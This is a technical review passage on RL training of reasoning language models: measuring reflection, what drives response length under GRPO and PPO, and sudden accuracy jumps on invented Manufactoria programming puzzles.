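d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed reflection through training itself. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each of three tasks: mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They tested it every 50 steps on a fixed set of problems, with eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures. Shorter mathematics runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B brought the total to more than a million traces.

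They looked for shifts, where the model drops one strategy and takes up another, instead of counting words. A filter first searched each trace for verbal cues, and GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had changed. On MATH-500, its judgments agreed well with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Only 6.3% of traces contained a shift.

Across all three tasks, the smaller Qwen model was right in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of those without. Most of that gap comes from the mix of tasks rather than from reflection. About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved.

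The mathematics results are more useful. The model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without, a gap of 18 points. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points, so more than half of the original gap came from the model shifting more often on problems it tended to get wrong.

The remaining 8 points do not prove that shifts do harm. Even on the same problem, a model may be more likely to change strategy in an attempt that is already going wrong, and that attempt might have failed without the shift too. Comparing finished traces, however many there are, cannot show whether the shift caused the failure.

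Across the checkpoints, shifts neither began to help nor became more frequent as training went on, but these runs changed the models only modestly.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy before | After | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 35.0% | 950 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 66.4% | 500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 48.4% | 500 |

Gains of four to eight points leave little room for a jump like the one reported for R1-Zero, so the study cannot show what reflection does around such a jump. Llama also gained more than Qwen in this study, the reverse of the Countdown result. The models and task were different, and Llama had more room to improve, but the reversal shows that a model's family does not reliably indicate its starting behaviour.

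d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set out a strict definition of an "aha moment". The model must have failed a problem at every earlier checkpoint, must rarely have shifted on it before, and must now do better in traces with a shift than it does on average. The detector fired on 1.8% of samples. Even that figure is shaky, because with eight answers per problem and shifts in 2.6% of mathematics traces, a typical problem has no trace with a shift at a given checkpoint. Where there is one, the third condition usually depends on that trace alone.

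The same detector found shifts in 5% of DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces in one analysis and at most 0.25% in another. In the first analysis, R1 got only 54% of the answers right when it did not shift, on a benchmark where the best models exceed 95%. Something in the test probably kept R1 from working normally, so these figures are weak evidence about the model.

### What reflection does to an answer

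A more direct method is to track the answer within a single trace. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked each possible answer in a trace, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

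More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection helped these models slightly but used many tokens. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. When Kang and colleagues automatically cut reflection short, they saved about a quarter of the tokens and lost up to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy.

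Kang and colleagues also found more reflection on easy problems than on hard ones. This appears to contradict Yang and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. On a hard problem, a model may hesitate and change course many times before it has an answer. Yang and colleagues count that hesitation as reflection, while Kang and colleagues count it as part of the first attempt. On an easy problem, the first answer comes early and leaves plenty of room for rechecking. Researchers correcting for difficulty therefore need to know which kind of reflection is in their data, because the bias can run in either direction.

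Some reflections make the answer worse. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO system and noticed what it calls the "Oops Moment". In one rollout, the model had found the right answer when it wrote "Wait, let me double check". It then added a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs that did not belong in the problem and gave the wrong answer, 15. The team calls such cases prevalent. In the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, final answers were more accurate than first answers, so reflection must have corrected more answers than it spoiled. This balance could be worse in a model that is still being trained.

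In one experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let their small Qwen model answer each question, then queried it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, the net result of 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. Simply drawing a fresh answer would have produced about as many losses as gains, so the added text or the extra room to work must have helped.

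The second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and changed about 23% of the right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy rose because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 66% accuracy would lose about seven points. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these harmful changes, but the value of reconsidering still depends on how often the first answer is right, which changes during training.

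Reflection can also sit in a trace without affecting the answer at all. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by making small changes to the numbers in a reasoning step and measuring how the model's confidence in its original final answer moved. They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The score of a step s is the average size of the two effects:

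$$\text{TTS}(s) = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{intact}}(s)| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}(s)|}{2}$$

Here Δ is the difference in confidence between the original and changed versions of the step. The test with intact context shows whether the answer depends on the step, and the test with altered context shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier work no longer supports it.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning it moves the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point. On MATH, about 35% of steps were decorative for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% were for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left the correct result in the model's self-check. The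 model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer.

A check that would have caught a mistake can still get a low score, because it changes nothing when the earlier work is sound. That is why the test with altered context matters more for self-checks. A sentence such as "let me verify this" in a trace does not guarantee that the model will use what it finds.

### Reading a rise in reflective words during a run

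If the rate of "wait" triples over 500 steps of GRPO training, the model's style has clearly changed, and answers that use the word more often have probably been earning above-average rewards. But GRPO reinforces whole answers, so the word could be spreading because it makes answers correct or because it happens to appear in answers that were correct anyway.

The rise would not show that the model had become better at correcting itself. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reasoning traces cut off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The models learned by imitating finished traces, not by reinforcement learning,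 but the result shows that a model can reflect more and score higher without the reflection fixing its mistakes.

A change in the training problems can produce the same curve. Suppose a model writes "wait" in 20% of its answers to easy problems and 50% of its answers to hard ones. If the share of hard problems in each batch grows from 30% to 70%, because the system drops problems the model always solves, the overall rate rises from 29% to 41% even though the model has not changed. Counting words on a fixed set of problems avoids this.

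A falling word count is just as ambiguous. Later in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown run, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still checking its work, but a word count would have shown less verification.

The most informative words may also have nothing to do with reflection. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that in Qwen models, reasoning in code correlated with MATH-500 accuracy during training. Any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate, so this does not make code a warning sign either. But an engineer who tracked only the word "wait" would have missed the change in style that accompanied the improvement.

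A better measurement, based on Kang and colleagues' method, would compare the accuracy of the model's first and final answers on the same problems at each saved checkpoint. If first-answer accuracy climbs from 40% to 60% and final accuracy from 42% to 62%, reflection adds two percentage points throughout, however often the model writes "wait". If first-answer accuracy stays at 40% while final accuracy rises to 62%, the model has learned to correct itself. This takes more compute than counting words, because another model has to read every trace to find the first answer. An engineer would probably run it only at intervals, which may be too far apart to warn of a quick jump.

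## Why do responses grow longer, and does length track ability?

Average response length is available at every training step, so it is much easier to track than the accuracy of first and final answers. In R1-Zero, it rose along with accuracy, and DeepSeek's developers took this as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. But responses can also grow for reasons unrelated to better reasoning.

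| Possible cause | What else should change |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning solves more problems | Correct answers get longer, especially on hard problems |
| The training objective favours long wrong answers | Wrong answers lengthen relative to correct ones, even after the reward levels off |
| The model fails to stop | More answers hit the length limit, while finished answers stay about as long as before |
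| The model changes its format | Length shifts quickly as code or markup appears or disappears |

### Longer reasoning can help

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to answer in three modes, which users select through the prompt. Comparing the modes shows what the same model gains on AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition, by writing longer responses.

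| Mode | Average tokens per answer | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Moving from low to medium mode adds more than 20 points on both AIME and HMMT. High mode uses about two and a half times as many tokens as medium mode, but adds less than one point on AIME and about four on HMMT. When long attempts succeed more often than short ones, training reinforces whatever made them long, and length and accuracy rise together.

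Whether responses grow longer depends on the training problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports two runs with the same vision-language model and algorithm. Responses grew longer when the training set combined visual questions with the DAPO mathematics problems, but their length collapsed when it contained only the visual questions. The paper attributes the difference to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics problems require.

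### How the objective can favour long wrong answers

*DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over the group. Without clipping and the drift penalty, the objective is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\left(\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,L_i}\right)$$

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. Every ratio starts at 1, so the weight of each token in the update is proportional to Aᵢ/Lᵢ. In the earlier example of a group with 4 correct answers out of 16, the weights would be:

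| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token at 500 tokens | Weight per token at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00116 | −0.000116 |
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.00346 | +0.000346 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a bias. Training penalises each token of a short wrong answer ten times as hard as each token of a long one, which favours long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the two effects start with equal total weight, and the formula alone does not show that average length must rise. It does suggest that wrong answers will lengthen relative to correct ones.

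The paper's corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length. The code divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. With a constant of 5,000, every token of a wrong answer in the example would have a weight of −0.25/5,000, or −0.00005, however long the answer was. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

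The researchers compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions. Under both, length and reward rose together at first. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar. The extra length under GRPO therefore had no visible benefit for this model, but some growth remained under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length term.

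### Did R1-Zero's training have this bias?

The published papers do not settle whether DeepSeek-R1's training divided each response's loss by its length, and outsiders would need DeepSeek's training code to find out. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* includes this division, but the one in the revised DeepSeek-R1 paper does not. A printed formula is also weak evidence of what the code computed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations of PPO, whose formula has no such division, and found that all five divided by length anyway.

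The lengths of R1-Zero's answers offer some indirect evidence. The paper that measured the correct answers also measured the wrong ones, again in characters and excluding answers that hit the length limit.

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Correct answers lengthened as much as wrong ones. A bias that favours short correct answers cannot directly explain this, although habits the model picked up in wrong answers could have spread to correct ones. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero solves many hard questions that the base model failed, and hard questions need longer answers.

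Tang and colleagues seem to claim the opposite. They left out the division by length in the first stage of training to encourage longer answers, and restored it later to stop length from growing without bound. Their argument is about an answer's total weight, not its weight per token. Without the division, a 5,000-token answer has ten times the total weight of a 500-token one, whether it is right or wrong. Removing the division should therefore encourage length when long answers tend to be right and discourage it when they tend to be wrong.

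Their run is not a clean test of the claim. During the first stage, they also raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, doubling it every 800 steps. The higher limit alone could have lengthened answers, as R1-Zero's higher limit may have done at step 8,200. The second stage began from a model they had fine-tuned on shortened solutions.

### Failure can lengthen answers in PPO too

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give a separate argument for PPO. PPO usually passes the final reward back through the answer with a discount λ, often 0.95, for each token. A token 100 places before the end then receives less than 1% of the reward. If R is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction, and the value model's other errors are small, the average advantage over an answer of T tokens is about

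$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lambda^k R \approx \frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, this comes to −0.02 at 500 tokens and −0.002 at 5,000. Long failures again receive a smaller penalty per token than short ones, and short successes receive a larger reward per token than long ones. Setting λ to 1 removes this effect but makes training much more sensitive to errors in the value model.

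To test the argument, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it on four olympiad problems, none of which it ever solved. Every answer earned −0.5, yet the answers grew longer as the loss (the quantity that training minimises) fell. The link between loss and length is partly arithmetic, since the formula divides by the answer's length, T. The growth itself is stronger evidence, because success could not have caused it when every answer scored the same.

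GRPO instead shortened answers on four unsolvable problems from the same benchmark. Every answer was wrong, so all the advantages were zero and only the drift penalty remained. The model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per answer, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. The two standard algorithms therefore moved length in opposite directions, although the model didn't learn to solve any of the problems with either one.

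Fatemi and colleagues also object to the explanation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They point out that when an answer gets longer, the sum over its tokens grows along with the token count it is divided by. This is true of the answer's total weight, but the bias argument depends on the weight per token, which still falls.

Another proposed mechanism for length changes in GRPO involves the token that marks the end of an answer. A negative advantage makes this token less likely, so the model is more likely to continue past that point next time, while a positive advantage makes it more likely to stop. This would happen even without division by length. But a negative advantage also lowers the probability of every other token in the answer, including those that kept it going, so the net effect on length is uncertain.

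On either account, length should grow while the model mostly fails and shrink once it succeeds more often. Fatemi and colleagues tested this with three sets of four AIME problems that the model initially solved 38%, 25% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose and answers became shorter on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO.

### Ten base models under one recipe

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of replications in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, choosing easier problems for weaker models. They rewarded only correct answers and left out the division by length. Responses still grew longer in nine of the ten models, so that division is not necessary for length growth.

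They also used two measurements that make average length easier to interpret. The clip ratio is the share of answers that hit the length limit, and the average stopped length is the average length of answers that ended normally. To see what the extra text contained, they used GPT-4o to look for behaviours such as verification and backtracking. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

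| Base model | Score before and after | Length | Reasoning behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | Finished answers about as long as before | Not a focus of the analysis |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Grew | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | About 300 to over 1,200 tokens in 80 steps | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
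| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Grew slowly | Common from the start, little change |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | Unstable, with many answers cut off | Rare throughout |

The model whose answers did not get longer gained 22.3 points, the most of the ten. It had a shorter context, only 4,000 tokens, and already did well on the kind of problem used for training. Still, its result shows that a large gain in accuracy does not require longer answers.

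Longer answers did not always contain more checking either. Most of the Qwen2.5 models wrote longer answers without reflecting more often. Mistral-7B's long answers were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Its score rose mainly because it improved from 21% to 75% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

Counting keywords would have missed much of the change in DeepSeek-Math-7B. The share of its answers containing words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" stayed low and nearly flat, while the reasoning behaviours identified using GPT-4o clearly increased. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model often recalculated a result or tried another case without using such words.

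In further experiments, responses grew rapidly longer with no gain in accuracy. This happened when Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on problems that were too hard for it, when they penalised Llama-3.1-8B for not putting its final answer in a box, and when they trained Mistral-Small-24B with only one or four sampled answers per question instead of eight or more. They describe these runs as unstable or collapsing. Early in such a run, a plot of length alone could look much like that of a successful run.

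### Why length sometimes falls first

A base model's early responses may include text that doesn't help it answer. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, on questions about spatial relationships. Its answers became shorter at first because it stopped writing HTML code. They then lengthened as accuracy improved, and over the whole run its score on CV-Bench, a visual benchmark, rose from 31.4% to 59.5%.

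An engineer watching only the average length would have seen it fall and then rise, and might have thought the model was reasoning less when it fell. Part of the later rise could also have come from the model using the new format more consistently.

Response length sometimes falls at first and does not rise again. In *AdaTooler-V* (2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 70% while answers quickly shortened and then levelled off. Earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to call image-analysis tools even for simple pictures, and during reinforcement learning it learned to skip the unnecessary calls.

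A format reward can also keep responses long without improving accuracy. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When only the answer was rewarded, responses quickly became short. Adding a format reward kept them about as long as the base model's, and nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% before training. The model did not work through the code to get its answer, and accuracy was similar with and without the format reward.

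### What happens when researchers change the length

Deliberately changing response length is a better test of whether length produces ability than correlations within a run, which cannot show cause. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the instruction-tuned version of their model, whose answers had stayed short and trivial in ordinary training. They added a reward of 0.001 for every token. Answers became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. In one example, the model listed where a giraffe was not standing until it ran out of tokens. If the 700-token limit from their main run applied here, a response that used every token would have earned 0.7 for length alone, close to the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

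Without the length reward, the same instruction-tuned model had improved from 55.6% to 66.0% while its answers shrank. Accuracy still rose to at least 65% when the researchers froze the language part of the model and trained only the rest, so better written reasoning probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

Raising the limit on length can be similarly unproductive. In a test with a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues found that a limit of 32,000 tokens led to much longer answers than one of 16,000 but only a slightly higher reward. They also shortened their trillion-parameter model's reasoning between training stages. They sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, had the model cut redundant passages, and retrained the original base model on the result. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. The retraining did more than shorten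 the text, so the shorter reasoning may not have caused the gain, but the long answers were clearly not essential.

Fatemi and colleagues took two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained them further with PPO on eight MATH problems that the models could sometimes solve. This training shortened the models' answers.

| Benchmark | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
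|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, response length fell by 54% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. All six mathematics scores also fell, by one to three points, although the researchers say that accuracy held steady or improved. Average accuracy rose only because of MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and engineering. The researchers also chose checkpoints that gave short answers with reasonable accuracy, which tends to make the trade-off look better.

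*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) selected its checkpoints in a similar way. It rewarded correct answers to easy problems more if they were shorter than the other correct answers in their group. Length fell considerably with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers had picked the shortest checkpoint whose accuracy on 200 validation problems was within a point of the original.

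*Shorter but not Worse* (2025) reports a larger gain from training that used easy problems to hold length down. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 33% to 70% during the first stage of training, while average response length fell. But at the start, more than 15% of the training answers hit the 16,000-token limit, so some of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish within it.

Training can also shorten answers too far. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove length almost to zero, as the model learned to answer questions about audio without any reasoning. The paper's method kept length stable only when it included a penalty on long answers. Without the penalty, length grew sharply without a matching gain in correctness.

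### Are shorter answers better?

Fatemi and colleagues go further and argue that shorter answers tend to be more accurate. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Much of this gap could again come from differences in problem difficulty.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested whether question difficulty explains why correct answers tend to be shorter. It sampled 256 answers per MATH-500 question from two small Qwen models and grouped the questions by difficulty. Correct answers were still shorter within each group. Cutting an answer short would not necessarily make it correct, since a model may keep writing because its reasoning has gone wrong. Average length was about the same before and after reinforcement learning.

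### Does length move before accuracy?

No published study appears to test, across many runs, whether changes in length come before changes in accuracy. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that failure makes answers longer and that training then reinforces the longer answers that happen to be correct, which implies that length can change first. But in their runs on solvable problems, accuracy rose as length fell, and they smoothed the curves over 50 steps, which makes it hard to see which change began first.

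The closest thing to a timing analysis is a short passage in *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on a method that groups training answers by length. Accuracy tended to improve while length was falling, for example around steps 310–330 and 340–350. The method creates cycles of short and long batches, so these two stretches are weak evidence about ordinary training. The same pattern appeared between steps 480 and 550 of a run without sorting, but three stretches chosen from two runs are not enough to establish a rule.

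Zeng and colleagues' ten runs would be a better place to look, because they tested every model every five steps. Their reported results are already evidence against using average length as a warning sign. Treating longer answers as a warning would have produced a false alarm for Mistral-7B on the hard problems, where accuracy did not improve, and no clear warning for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained the most. Also tracking the clip ratio would probably have exposed the false alarm, but it would not have helped predict Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement.

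## When has accuracy jumped under controlled conditions?

Zeng and colleagues used ordinary mathematics problems, and their base models may have been trained on similar ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted tasks that were new to the model and that it could not do at the start. They built DELTA, a benchmark of programming problems generated from templates, and trained models on narrow sets of these problems. In the main run, the model solved under 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, and then its accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%.

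DELTA calls this grokking, a term for when small networks memorise their training examples and only much later start getting new ones right. In DELTA, the score jumps on the training problems themselves, so the two may have little in common beyond the shape of the curve.

### The Manufactoria puzzles

Manufactoria is a Flash game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, such as BRRB for blue, red, red, blue. A factory has two kinds of machine. A puller removes the front symbol from the tape and routes the robot according to that symbol's colour, and a painter adds a symbol at the end. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language, so that a model can write a factory as text and a program can run it on test tapes.

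The model cannot have seen such programs before, because the researchers invented the language. They also wrote new puzzles instead of reusing the game's own, whose solutions existed only as images on old websites. The puzzles come in 14 families. In the HAS family, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as BRRR, and reject all others. This family has 742 training problems and 100 test problems.

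The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions. In one published attempt at the BRRR puzzle, the model wrote a factory that rejected a robot at the first symbol that did not match. The factory therefore accepted tapes that begin with BRRR but rejected RBRRR, which contains BRRR starting at the second symbol. The answer's table of test cases also wrongly listed BBRRR as accepted. After training, the model wrote a factory that, when a match failed partway, returned to an earlier state and kept reading.

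### From partial credit to mastery

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS test problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues first trained it with GRPO and a pass/fail reward, which a program earned only by passing all of a problem's tests. The run stalled because there were no successes to reinforce.

They then gave partial credit, equal to the share of tests a program passed. The faulty BRRR factory handles every tape that lacks the sequence and every tape that begins with it. If 2 of 10 test tapes contain the sequence further along, the factory earns 0.8 instead of 0. Partial credit rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%. Mostly correct programs probably scored so well that the few perfect ones had little advantage.

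Neither reward worked alone, but training succeeded when the researchers used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched back to pass/fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, under 1% of programs were fully correct. Accuracy then jumped, and the trained model solved all the test problems. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so the plateau lasted roughly 32 hours.

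### Other jumps in the same study

In a second set of problems, the model must write a program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The training mixture covered six variations, such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls, with 1,000 easy problems each. The starting model could already solve a few of these problems, so Sun and colleagues used the pass/fail reward from the beginning. The pass rate stayed near zero for a long stretch, then jumped to about 0.7 around step 200. They report no change in the training at that point, whereas R1-Zero's training did change at step 8,200.

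Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, showed the same plateau and jump on HAS, as did Qwen3-4B-Instruct on REGEX, where the whole tape must match a pattern. When the researchers kept training after the REGEX score had levelled off near its peak, performance collapsed. They recommend stopping early or stabilising the training, but report no measurement that predicted the collapse.

In a separate comparison on REGEX, the starting model occasionally solved the puzzles, so it could learn from pass/fail rewards alone, but it improved slowly and sometimes got worse. When the same model was given 100 steps of partial-credit training before the pass/fail training, it improved faster and more steadily.

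### What an observer could have known during the plateau

Halfway through the HAS plateau, the pass rate was under 1%, which fits both a run that is about to succeed and one that never will. The rate could have risen ninetyfold during the plateau, from 0.01% to 0.9%, and still looked flat on a chart running from 0 to 100%. Each step produced 768 programs (16 attempts at each of 48 problems), so a rate of 0.01% would yield about one fully correct program every 13 steps, while 0.9% would yield about seven per step.

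The paper does not give these counts, so it is unclear whether accuracy was flat during the plateau or growing steadily at a level too low to notice. An engineer with the raw logs could have checked. Fifty steps contain 38,400 programs, of which about 38 would be correct at a rate of 0.1% and 77 at 0.2%. The lower count would typically vary by about six by chance, or more if the successes cluster on a few problems, so a doubling should have been noticeable. The engineer could then have seen that the model was improving, but not when the jump would come.

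The published training curves show only pass rates, not response length, entropy or counts of reflective words, so they can't show whether any of these changed before the pass rate jumped. In a training set of mixed difficulty, easier problems could hide such a jump in the average, so Sun and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest problems separately.

### Runs that looked alike and ended differently

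In the PREPEND family, the task is to build a factory that puts given symbols, such as BR, at the front of a tape. This is awkward because painters can only add symbols at the end. One solution is to paint a yellow marker followed by BR, move the original symbols one by one from the front to the back, and stop when the marker reaches the front. On these puzzles, partial credit again rose and levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

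The partial-credit curve would have been little help in telling HAS from PREPEND. It rose only modestly on PREPEND, but with one run of each, nobody could have known in advance how large a rise was enough. Counting fully correct programs might have worked better. A hundred steps produce 76,800 programs, so a success rate of 0.01% would yield about eight correct programs on HAS, against none on PREPEND. But 0.01% is only the paper's upper bound. If the true rate on HAS was a tenth of that, the expected number of successes would be below one, and the engineer could easily have seen none.

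Sun and colleagues do not report a pass/fail stage for PREPEND, though it would presumably have stalled without any correct programs. PREPEND is therefore an example of a failed warm-up, not of a 450-step plateau with no later jump in accuracy.

Two other runs come closer to that. Sun and colleagues replaced the partial-credit warm-up with easier puzzles, training the model on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. In COMPR, the factory must read the tape as a binary number and accept it if it is large enough. REGEX and COMPR had been about equally hard for four language models. The model almost completely mastered HAS after training on REGEX, but its pass rate on HAS stayed low after COMPR.

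The model trained on COMPR solved some HAS puzzles but did not master them before training ended, whereas in the main run a low pass rate was followed by mastery. Even a count of correct programs could therefore have misled an engineer. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the content of the puzzles, since REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns in a tape. An engineer could have noticed this similarity before training, without any curve. But the researchers offer this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on a single pair of runs.

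Accuracy can also stay flat throughout training. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods never earned a reward on a hard graph-search task. Two of them scored intermediate steps by sampling continuations, and they still failed after about five times as much training. Such scores are zero wherever no continuation succeeds, whereas Manufactoria's test cases give credit to partly correct programs. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding easier versions of the task, although they tested this only on graph search.

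### Moving the date of the jump

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the HAS plateau. Each step used 48 of the 742 problems, so each problem came up about once every 15 steps. When a problem returned, they combined the new attempts with up to three of the model's latest successful answers. The jump came earlier, but the climb afterwards was slower, probably because the reused answers came from older versions of the model. In another variant, they showed the model the tests it had failed and let it continue its answer. The jump again came earlier, but training was less stable, and the model often kept its original wrong solution.

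The timing of a jump therefore depends on the training method as well as the model and the task. A forecast made during the plateau would hold only if the engineers did not change the method.

It is also unclear how much the timing of the jump would vary by chance. The published settings list a single random seed, and no other team appears to have published a replication. ML Anthology lists the paper under ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, but reviewers do not normally rerun experiments of this size. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar plateau and jump mathematically, which supports the idea but does not replicate the result.

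### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether a model gains a new ability in a jump like the one on HAS or gets better at using one it already had. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, engineers can find the problems on which accuracy could jump by sampling many answers from the model before training. This test will miss some new abilities if training creates them.

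Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for the first view, often called sharpening. They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

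A model given many attempts can guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. Of the 25 problems checked for the starting model, 24 had at least one sound solution. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two AIME problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration could change it.

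HAS is not a clear counterexample, even though pass@128 was zero before training and the trained model solved every test problem. Zero successes do not rule out a small chance of success. If the starting model wrote a correct program once in 10,000 attempts, 128 attempts at each of 100 problems would still produce no success 28% of the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every correct answer has some probability under any language model, so the practical question is which problems a model can solve with a large but finite amount of computing power.

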